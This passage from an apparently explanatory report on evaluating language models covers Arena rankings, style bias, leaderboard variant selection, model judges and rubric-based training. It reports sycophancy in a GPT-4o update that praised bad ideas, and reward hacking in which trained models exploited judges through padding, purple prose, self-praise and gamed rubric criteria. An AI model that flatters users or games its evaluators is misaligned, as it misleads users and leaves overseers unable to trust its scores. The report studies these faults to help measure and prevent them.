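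The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the model hadn't just learned preferences peculiar to the people who trained it. But both groups were contractors judging responses to other people's requests, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that they hadn't established how the models would perform with broader groups of users or where people disagree about what the model should do.

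A single ranking can completely hide disagreement among readers. Suppose 60% of readers prefer plain letters and 40% prefer ornate ones, and each reader votes for their preferred kind 90% of the time. If one model writes plain letters and another writes ornate ones, the plain model wins 58% of the votes (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), a lead of 56 points on the Elo scale.

| Readers | Votes for the plain model | Plain model's lead |
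|---|---|---|
| The 60% who like plain letters | 90% | +382 |
| The 40% who like ornate letters | 10% | −382 |
| Everyone | 58% | +56 |

The 56-point lead makes the two models look fairly close, but every reader strongly prefers one of them. If enough lovers of ornate prose joined the site to reverse the proportions, the ranking would reverse too, even though neither model had changed. A developer who had only these two styles to choose from and trained only for the highest rating would make the model write plainly for everybody, which would disappoint two readers in five. A third model that could tell the readers apart and give each one the style they prefer would beat the plain model about 66% of the time, so a ranking can reward a model that suits different tastes.

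### Length, formatting and tone

Voters tend to favour longer answers with more formatting. In 2024, the research group that then ran the site tried to measure how much this affected the ranking (LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024)). It added four features of style to the Bradley–Terry calculation: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The program estimated each model's strength and the effect of each feature at the same time:

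log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + g × (style of A − style of B)

The program estimates g, the effect of a feature, from the votes, just as it estimates the strengths. Differences are proportional, so 20 extra tokens matter much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the researchers put the features on the usual statistical scale, an answer that was longer by one standard deviation would beat an equally strong one about 56% of the time. That advantage is worth 43 points, the same as the gap between first and fifteenth place in the November 2026 creative writing ranking.

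| Model | Overall rank | Rank after controlling for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The same method can estimate the effect of tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a 100-point lead. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them. When the calculation also included tone and emoji, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

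A more serious fault is that voters may choose confident answers that are wrong. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer had invented a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge argues that voters reward whatever looks competent, but it sells human ratings, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The 52% is also unlikely to hold for Arena's votes in general. If ties are left out, random votes would disagree with Surge about half the time, and random votes couldn't produce a ranking in which the best model beats a small one 82% of the time. The individual examples are more convincing, because a voter who doesn't remember the film has no quick way to notice the invented line.

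### Is style part of the value?

Lambert objects to treating style as a distortion. Critics used to dismiss training on human feedback as "just style transfer", but he replies that style is a large part of what people value in writing. A new telling of a familiar story can become a bestseller, and the way a writer presents information is closely tied to what the reader learns from it. His example is Meta's Llama 3, which did very well on Arena. The accepted explanation is that it was more succinct, clever and fun than other models of its time. He argues that training would still be worth something if it only made a model more fun to use.

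Critics reply that a measurement should separate these things. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users with typical requests find an output, not how well a model does in long, consequential tasks. Someone who spends thirty seconds on an answer may not be able to tell whether it is useful or only persuasive.

Lambert accepts part of this. He says answers get longer because the average rater, judging quickly, finds longer ones more thorough and even more trustworthy. Around 2023 and 2024, he says, researchers trained small models to be so chatty that they beat GPT-4 on automatic chat tests, though few people wanted to use them. AlpacaEval and WildBench, two such tests, added corrections for length. But he doesn't think all added length is bad. Starling Beta, a model from March 2024, rose ten places on Arena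 after training on preferences. Its answers got longer, and he judges that the extra length helped the raters.

The disagreement over whether ratings should count style is mostly about what the user asked for. In a letter to an old friend, style is what the user wants, so a score that ignored it would be useless. Headings and emoji don't help someone who asks for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times. An average over all requests doesn't separate the cases where a stylistic feature adds value from those where it distracts.

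Statistical control is a reasonable compromise because it lets people see the ranking with and without the effect of style. Arena made it the default for most of its rankings, but by August 2025 had announced an exception for web search, where style seemed to work differently. However, the method also removes the effect of anything that goes with length, including useful detail. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where an answer that sets out its steps is both longer and better. To separate the effect of length from that of quality, researchers would have to show voters the same content at different lengths, chosen at random, and LMSYS said it planned trials of this kind. Even that might not work for stories, because doubling a story's length changes its content.

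### Entering many models and keeping the best

Companies can also improve their rating by choosing which version of a model to enter. In April 2025 Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick appeared on the leaderboard. According to Surge, when it was asked for the time, it replied with bulleted options, bold text and emoji but no answer. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. They added the public version as a separate entry, which ranked 237th in creative writing in November 2026.

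Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release. They gathered data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and argued that a company that tests many variants and publishes only the best one will get an inflated score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.

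They tried it themselves with two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so a gap this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. By the same calculation, a company that entered 20 identical copies and kept the best score could expect to gain about 20 points. Real variants also differ from each other, which increases the gain from choosing the best one. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and in a simulation with 20 variants, the best score was about 50 points higher than a single entry's.

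*The Leaderboard Illusion* also gives a larger gain, about 100 points from only ten variants, which doesn't fit the simulation it describes. LMArena, which runs the site, disputed that claim in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that the numbers in the original plot were unrelated to Chatbot Arena. The 50-point estimate is safer, and it is still larger than the current gap between first and fifteenth place in creative writing.

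Companies may still test several variants in private. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each variant needs at least 1,000 votes before the company normally sees a result. If the company then releases a model, its score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. New votes remove the part of the gain that was due to luck, but the company keeps the advantage of having picked the variant that best suits Arena's voters, which may not be the one that best suits its customers.

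Companies also receive conversations from the site, which are useful for training. Singh and colleagues trained copies of a model on the same amount of data, with different proportions from Arena. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena's prompts. With 70%, it won 49.9%. Training on this data is partly legitimate, because Arena's prompts come from real people and a model should get better at answering them. But the model improved little on other tasks, which suggests that much of the gain was specific to the test.

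### The GPT-4o update

Developers can also train on users' ratings directly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the updated model praising bad ideas and encouraging poor decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and it acknowledged that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. The usual tests before the release had looked good, and people in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the checks that could hold back a release tested for sycophancy.

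More ratings wouldn't have prevented this. If each user is a little more likely to reward a flattering reply, a million ratings only measure that tendency more precisely. The few experienced testers noticed the fault, perhaps because they were judging the model's character and not a single reply. Users noticed it too, once they had seen enough flattery to recognise the pattern, but they couldn't report it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer.

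OpenAI changed several things at once and never published the effect of the ratings alone, so the case isn't a controlled experiment. It does fit the results on tone, where Arena's voters preferred enthusiastic answers. Researchers can also measure sycophancy automatically, so a measurable alignment task might have caught a fault that human ratings had helped to cause.

### Cotra's proposal and the sandwich test

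Raters who don't know enough to see what is wrong with an answer are harder to correct than raters swayed by flattery, which is fairly easy to recognise once someone points it out. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, gave the example of health advice from GPT-3. Its training data included so much about symptoms and remedies that it could probably have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate them instead. Cotra asked how people with less knowledge of illness than the model could train it to give the best advice it could.

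She proposed that alignment researchers try to make existing models as useful as possible on what she called fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice, summarizing text and writing stories, for which no simple program gives an adequate training signal. Go isn't a fuzzy task, because a program can determine who won. She saw this work as practice for supervising future systems that would be better than people at nearly everything.

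One commenter objected that people can't reliably evaluate such outputs, so a project that judged its success only by human feedback would produce things that look good without being good. The commenter expected these projects to fail completely, but also to give the most impressive demonstrations, because their training would have optimised the outputs to look good to people, including investors and engineers.

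Cotra agreed that this was a major problem, but she thought machine learning researchers would be more impressed by a method that got good work out of a model despite its raters' ignorance than by results that relied on feedback alone. She had also proposed a way to test whether a method does this, which she called sandwiching because the model is better at the task than one group of people and worse than another.

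Translation between English and French is one of her examples. People fluent in both languages first train a model with their demonstrations and feedback, which shows how good its translations can be. Then people who know only one of the languages, perhaps with a dictionary, try to train it to the same standard. They can use any help that doesn't come from the fluent group, such as splitting the work into small questions, having other models explain difficult phrases, or asking the translating model to explain its reasons in simpler terms. The researchers then compare the two results. If raters who can't read French produce a model that translates as well as the one trained by fluent speakers, their method has overcome the limits of their own judgement. The comparison also shows whether their model merely sounds fluent in English.

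The commenter liked the test but gave an 80% chance that no general method would pass it without major new ideas. People have faced similar problems for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants usually write a worse contract together than an owner who also knows the law. Cotra answered that few people had yet worked on the problem for AI, and that nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard.

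A sandwich test also needs a group whose judgement is good enough to serve as the standard. Fluent speakers can fill this role for translation, and scientists can fill it for summaries of papers in their own field. For models that are better than every expert, Cotra suggests either giving experts and non-experts the same assistance and checking whether they train models that behave alike, or comparing the results with what later turns out to be right.

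Another commenter said that experts and other people may disagree on moral questions such as abortion without either group being mistaken. Better experts wouldn't solve this problem, because teaching one group to reproduce the other's answers wouldn't correct anything. Stories have the same problem. If general readers learned to choose the excerpts that trained writers choose, a sandwich test would count it as a success, but those readers might then get stories they enjoy less. The letter to an old friend doesn't fit the test, because no expert knows better than the sender how it should sound.

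## Model judges and rubrics

Training a language model on open-ended requests can take hundreds of thousands of judgements, far more than most developers can pay people to make. Many developers therefore use another model as the judge. Premise 2 implies that such a judge should agree with readers about as often as readers agree with each other. It also implies a requirement that is harder to meet, which is that the judge's scores stay trustworthy once developers train models to raise them.

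### Pairwise judges, rubric graders and reward models

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads a request and two answers and picks the better one. The developer writes an instruction, such as "choose the letter that a careful editor would prefer". Since many models favour an answer because of its position, the developer usually runs each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and can count conflicting verdicts as a tie. People should also judge a sample of the pairs, because otherwise nobody knows whose taste the judge matches.

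A rubric grader reads one answer together with a list of criteria. In *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models on open-ended writing, the grader goes through the list in order and gives each item a score and a comment. Someone first has to choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts. A model can draft them, but Gunjal, Wang and colleagues found in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that it drafts them better when it can see a good answer. They had models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions.

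A trained reward model needs the most human work, because it learns from thousands of pairs in which people chose one output over the other. But nobody has to put into words what makes a letter good. A reward model usually gives a number without reasons, so a developer may not notice that it has learned to reward length.

### A condolence letter that scores 0.8

The usual rubric score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

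score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is a criterion's weight, and each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a user wants to write to a neighbour, Ruth, whose husband Daniel has died after a long illness. The rubric has five criteria of equal weight: the letter names Daniel, expresses sympathy, offers specific help, stays under 150 words and doesn't play down the loss. The model's letter names Daniel, says how sorry the writer is, offers to bring dinner on Thursday and runs to 120 words. It also tells Ruth that at least she will be free to travel now. It meets four of the five criteria, so it scores 0.8.

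A kind letter of 170 words that meets all the other criteria also scores 0.8, though Ruth might keep it for years and the first letter could end the friendship.

Weights can fix this if somebody anticipates the problem. If the last criterion counts six times as much as each of the others, the tactless letter scores 4/10 and the long one 9/10. But weights can't penalize a fault that no criterion covers. A letter generic enough to send to any widow could meet all five criteria and score 10/10.

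Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. In their experiments, this worked better than the weighted sum, and they say fixed weights can be brittle. A grader that scores the letter as a whole could penalise the remark about travel more heavily than its weight requires. However, the developer can no longer see exactly how the grader reached the score.

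### How often judges agree with people

Agreement between model and human judges varies widely by task. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH for *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, combining 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already judged. They had 11 models judge the same items, mostly with the instructions the human raters had received. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with the human scores on datasets that used a graded scale. The correlation was 0.78 on recipes, higher than the 0.65 that a single human rater typically reached against the group. On one set of conversations it was 0.26, compared with 0.56 for a single rater. All the models did poorly at judging how engaging a text was, which suggests they may also struggle to judge stories.

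Some measurable alignment tasks were among those where model judges agreed least with people. On one dataset of judgements about whether conversations were safe, GPT-4o's agreement with people was −0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Models sometimes refused to rate such material, and the researchers replaced the missing ratings with random answers. That would pull agreement towards zero, not below it.

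On graded scales, every model's ratings agreed more closely with those of non-experts than with those of experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up easily. The models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is what developers mostly need them to judge. Both comparisons are confounded, because the groups of datasets also differed in task and difficulty.

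The JUDGE-BENCH models are old by now. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including several from early 2026. They used MT-Bench, where experts had chosen between chatbot answers, and JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. (JudgeBench is unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH.)

| Judge | Agreement with people's preferences (MT-Bench) | Agreement with the correct answer (JudgeBench) |
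|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |

From GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreement on correctness rose by about 30 points, while agreement on preferences rose by less than two. A likely reason is that people disagree about preferences, which limits how well any judge can match them. Better models may therefore solve judging for verifiable tasks but barely improve it for letters and stories.

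Norman and colleagues warn that raw agreement flatters a judge. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They calculate that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If each answer wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The 85% figure excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, so the judge may be good at picking clear winners but poor at recognising ties.

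### Training a judge of stories

*LitBench* compares asking a strong model to judge fiction with training a smaller one on readers' choices. The researchers paired stories from the WritingPrompts forum that answered the same premise, and treated the story with more upvotes as the readers' choice. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They also kept only pairs in which the winner was the newer story, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. The longer story still won in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length didn't favour either story. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

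| Judge | Agreement with the readers' choice |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extra training | 73% |
| Model trained on the pairs, which writes out its reasons first | 72% |
| Best reward models trained on the pairs | 78% |

Upvotes are a rough proxy for quality, since readers also upvote stories for their humour, the author's reputation and good timing. But the training did teach small models something about what the forum's readers like. Correcting for length also mattered, because a model trained without the correction strongly favoured the longer story in most pairs.

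The trained judge did much less well on stories written by models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 premises, and the judge picked the best and worst of each set. Readers agreed with its choice only 56.4% of the time. One model's stories are probably more alike than those of two strangers on Reddit, so this test is harder, but reward models have to make this kind of comparison in training. On five outside tests of writing quality, which mostly use edited or model-written text, the judge's accuracy was close to chance on four and 67% on the other.

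### Position, length and self-preference

A model judge can give consistent but wrong verdicts. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts whenever they repeated a comparison, yet chose the answer in one of the two positions about 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no position bias. Running each comparison in both orders reveals this bias but requires twice as many judgments.

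Evidence is mixed on whether model judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired answers with expanded versions of themselves and found large differences between model families. Gemini and Llama judges favoured the expanded version, Claude leaned towards the shorter one and GPT-4o was about neutral. The second test is more informative because ordinary long and short answers also differ in content. Developers should therefore test the judge they plan to use instead of assuming that it favours long answers or that it has no length bias.

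Judges also tend to favour their own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer avoids commas, so they could tell when a judge was wrong. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failed output if they had written it. On code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. It made few mistakes overall, and many of them may have occurred because it misread a problem in the same way when writing the code and when grading it, not because it favoured its own code.

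On HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 medical conversations, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, enough to change the order of leading models. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception and graded its own answers more harshly than others'. A majority vote of judges from five companies reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Hiding the models' names also did little in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, whether or not it could see who had written them. The bias can also extend to other models' outputs. In the 2026 study of 200 stories, the Llama judge gave other companies' models perfect marks for creativity.

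### Training models on rubric scores

A developer can use the scores from any of these graders as the reward in reinforcement learning. Gunjal and colleagues had a small model write 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini graded every answer against that question's rubric. In one experiment they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
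|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model that was shown a good answer wrote rubrics about as useful as those written by people. With a separate set of 20,000 medical questions, rubric training beat training on plain overall scores by up to 31% in relative terms. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question. But GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and testing, and no people rated them, so the trained model may partly have learned what GPT-4o mini scores highly.

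Rubrics can also supplement answer keys. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining exact rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than either kind alone.

At least one study of storytelling has results from human raters. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,388 story requests for just under $500. The rubric awards up to 100 points for qualities such as character depth and voice, and deducts points for ten kinds of fault, including predictability and generic language. Gemini 3 Flash graded the stories during training, and each batch included a published human story as an example of high-scoring work.

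With GPT-5.4 as a separate judge, the model's average score rose from 18.5 to 52.1. The human stories averaged 68.7. Two people also rated 60 outputs without knowing which model had written them. They favoured the trained model over the original in 67.5% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 55% to 80%), counting each tie as half a win. They rated the trained model level with a model three times its size.

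The gain is real, but it is smaller in people's ratings than in the judge's. Gemini 3 Flash also compared stories in pairs, and its ratings imply that the trained model would beat the original about 87% of the time and the larger model about 68% of the time, compared with 67.5% and 51% in people's ratings. This difference doesn't prove that the model exploited its judge, because the requests were different and noise in the ratings of only two people would pull their figures towards 50%.

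Rajendhran and colleagues saw models exploit the rubric in smaller ways. Models trained towards the good qualities wrote purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language. Very short stories scored too well because they contained fewer sentences to fault, so the researchers reduced the reward for short stories. Even after these changes, the human raters found some of the prose heavy and overloaded with jargon.

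### What training does to a judge

Chat models showed an early version of this problem in 2023 and 2024. Small, chatty models beat the fixed opponent more and more often on AlpacaEval, which uses a model as the judge, without matching gains on Arena. Lambert called this the "chattiness paradox" in *How RLHF works, part 2*, published in the Interconnects newsletter in spring 2024.

His explanation is that the training and the test had the same bias. Developers often trained on preferences from GPT-4, which favours long answers in a style like its own. Training made that style more likely, and the automatic tests then gave it higher scores. The same methods, used in moderation, also made models better and more pleasant to use, so a rising score could reflect real improvement or the shared bias.

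A judge can start out accurate and become useless without changing. Suppose a judge compares pairs of letters and agrees with readers on 80% of ordinary pairs, but on only 30% of pairs in which one letter contains a flowery phrase that the judge overrates. If 2% of pairs contain the phrase, the judge agrees with readers 79% of the time overall. Training rewards the phrase, so the model uses it more. Once 60% of pairs contain it, the judge agrees with readers only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

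Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on short stories. Qwen3-8B wrote the stories and a copy of it served as the judge. Claude Opus 4.1 played the part of a human expert whose time is scarce. They give a rough rule for what a small training step does:

change in the expert's average score ≈ step size × average of (judge's score above its mean × expert's score)

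The right-hand side is positive if the judge and the expert tend to agree about which of the model's current stories are better than average. So a mediocre judge can still improve a model at first. But the rule applies only to the stories the model writes now, and each training step changes those stories.

The expert's score rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps while the judge's kept rising, and agreement between the two also fell. Training directly on the expert's scores had gained 39 points out of 100. Training with the weak judge achieved only 8% of that gain before the decline began. Even with direct training, the model's stories eventually lost their variety, and the researchers had to stop the training by hand.

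*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger experiment on medical and scientific questions. Before training, one of the training judges, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria. Among the medical criteria that this judge newly marked as met during training, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. A typical mistake was to give full credit when an answer contained only one of the two things a criterion asked for.

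A stronger judge, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, did much better. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of the judge's new medical credits, with no upward trend. So a good enough judge can keep fairly measuring whether an answer meets the rubric, at least for the length of this experiment.

But the answers did not necessarily get better. The panel's models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A condolence rubric weighted this way would reward the model for adding more memories and offers of help, even if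 the message became so long that Ruth stopped reading.

All of these judges were models, but Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel's verdicts on individual criteria against those of human graders. Conciseness fell the most. Some patients might want a longer answer, but few would want one with more false claims.

Developers can watch for exploitation by having a second, stronger judge score the same outputs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias in either judge shifts its scores by a constant amount, so a growing gap between the two judges' scores suggests exploitation. The method can't detect a weakness that both judges share. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a judge known biases, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The trained model learned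 to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, and in all six it did worse at the task than a model trained without the bias. Yet some of these models scored no lower on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses a pairwise judge.

Agreement with people before training is therefore weak evidence of a judge's fairness afterwards, because training replaces the outputs it was tested on with outputs that the judge scores higher. The most accurate judge on a fixed test may not be the best one to train against. Writing out reasons lowered judges' accuracy on *LitBench*'s fixed test, but when Ye and Benton taught their judge to reproduce the expert's written feedback, it lasted much longer in training than a judge that had learned only the expert's numbers, which failed within about 200 steps each time.

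The most promising remedy is to keep correcting the judge. Ye and Benton paused training every few hundred steps, collected the expert's comments on the model's latest stories and trained the judge on those comments. This achieved the full gain with a third as many expert judgements as direct training, or about 80% of the gain with a twentieth as many. Rewriting the judge's rubric instead achieved at most 35% of the gain, and later rewrites added little.

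Even the version with the fewest expert judgements used thousands of them. The expert was a single model, which Ye and Benton acknowledge simplifies real experts' preferences. Human readers often disagree about stories, so a developer who used people instead would have to decide whose comments should correct the judge.

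## Mixed benchmarks and graded real work

Some researchers have tried to make tests resemble what people do with language models while keeping the scoring as objective as they can. MixEval selects questions that resemble real queries and have answer keys, while WildBench keeps users' own requests and has a model grade the answers with checklists. Composite indices average the results of many tests. GDPval asks professionals to compare a model's work with that of a person in the same occupation.

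### Matching what users ask

In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) aimed to grade models as fairly as an answer key allows, but on a wider range of questions than such tests usually cover. They trained a model that found about two million queries in Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. For each query in a sample, a program then searched 18 existing benchmarks for the question closest in meaning. The matched questions and their answer keys became a test of 4,000 items, from which the researchers selected 1,000 mostly difficult ones as MixEval-Hard.

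MixEval's ranking of models had a rank correlation of 0.93 with Arena's, and MixEval-Hard's had one of 0.96, the highest of any benchmark in the comparison. Running MixEval cost about 6% as much as running MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, whereas collecting enough votes to place one model on Arena would have cost nearly $3,000 at the usual rates for online piecework. The researchers can rebuild the test within a minute from a new sample of queries. Across five versions, in which most of the questions differed, a model's score typically varied by less than half a point. Because the questions change, memorising one version helps a model less, although it may have seen the 18 public benchmarks that all the questions come from.

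MixEval contains almost nothing open-ended. Nearly a third of its questions come from TriviaQA and another fifth from MMLU. A program matched each query from the web to the question in the pool that was closest in meaning, so the test reflects the subjects people ask about but not what they want done. For example, a query about how to shorten a letter to an old friend might have been matched to a question about the history of the postal service.

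The test's close agreement with Arena's voters is therefore surprising. Some of it probably reflects general ability. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that looks nothing like typical web queries, had a correlation of 0.78 with Arena's ranking, while BoolQ, whose questions come from real Google searches, had a correlation of only 0.37. In 2024, models that knew more and reasoned better tended to be better at most things, so a broad test of suitable difficulty could rank them roughly as voters did. Matching the questions to real queries also helped, since the correlation was clearly lower when Ni and colleagues mixed questions from the same benchmarks without matching them individually.

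*WildBench* (2024) keeps the open-ended requests. It contains 1,024 difficult tasks, selected from more than a million logged chatbot conversations and reviewed by hand. The paper criticises AlpacaEval for its many simple requests, including about 20 for recipes. For each WildBench task, language models wrote a checklist of questions for the judge to consider. A checklist for the letter might include "Is the date of the visit still there?" and "Is the tone still warm?"

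The judge either scores an answer from 1 to 10 or compares it with answers from three other models of different strengths. A comparison can count as a tie if the judge finds one answer only slightly better and that answer is much longer. For leading models, the comparisons correlated with Arena's ratings at 0.98 and the 1-to-10 scores at 0.95. These correlations use the ratings themselves, while MixEval's use only the order of the models, so the 0.98 doesn't show that WildBench matched Arena better than MixEval-Hard did.

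### What a high correlation leaves open

A benchmark can have a very high correlation with Arena and still get the best models in the wrong order. If no two models tie, the rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models exactly as Arena does, except that it puts the top four in reverse order. Those four are out of place by 3, 1, 1 and 3, so Σd² is 20 and ρ is 1 − 120/7,980, or about 0.985. That is higher than MixEval-Hard's correlation, but somebody who used the benchmark to pick the best model would get the one Arena ranks fourth.

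Ni and colleagues' own results include something similar:

| Model | MixEval-Hard score | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 1,287 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 63.5 | 1,248 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62.6 | 1,256 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7 | 1,258 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.0 | 1,102 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42.8 | 1,178 |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 23.8 | 927 |

Voters should prefer GPT-4o to MPT-7B-Chat about 89% of the time, and nearly any test would rank that pair correctly. Pairs like this make the overall correlation so high. MixEval-Hard reverses Arena's order for the second, third and fourth models, but their Arena ratings are practically tied, within 10 points of each other, so the reversal may be noise in the votes. Noise is a less likely explanation for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, which are level on MixEval-Hard even though the 76-point gap in their Arena ratings means voters should choose Haiku about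 61% of the time.

Arena is also a flawed standard because its voters tend to favour long, enthusiastic answers. A benchmark that ignored style and ranked models only by how useful their answers were would agree less with those votes, and so look worse by this measure. Developers who pick or tune benchmarks for their correlation with Arena can end up copying its voters' biases, even if they collect no votes themselves. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that Arena isn't the only indicator of what people prefer, and found that its users' questions were more technical than those on the web in general.

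### Weights are value judgements

A composite index avoids relying on any single test by averaging several, but somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose an index covers mathematics and writing:

| Model | Mathematics | Writing | Average at equal weights | Average if mathematics counts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 78 |
| B | 80 | 72 | 76 | 76.8 |

Model B leads at equal weights and model A leads when mathematics counts for 60%, with the two tied at about 54.5%. The scores aren't in dispute, so better measurement can't settle which model is ahead. An engineer and a speechwriter could sensibly choose different models from the same table. Even equal weights assume that a point in writing is worth exactly as much as a point in mathematics.

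The spread of scores on each test also affects how much that test influences the combined ranking. If ten models range from 40 to 95 in mathematics but only from 65 to 72 in writing, an index that weights the two equally will rank the models mostly by their mathematics scores.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but Fable led the software engineering version by 167 to 164. Epoch uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each language model's ability together from all the scores, rather than setting weights by hand. But the choice of benchmarks still affects the ranking much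 as weights would, because adding enough software tests could put Fable ahead.

### What goes into the Artificial Analysis index

The testing company Artificial Analysis gives explicit weights to the parts of its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, grouped into four categories that count for 25% each.

| Category | Test | Weight | How it is scored |
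|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Model judges, using rubrics and paired comparisons |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | A program checks the final state of simulated office software |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | A model judge with a rubric, all criteria required |
| Coding | FrontierCode | 15% | Unit tests, and a model judge with a rubric |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench | 10% | Automatic tests |
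| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Automatic tests |
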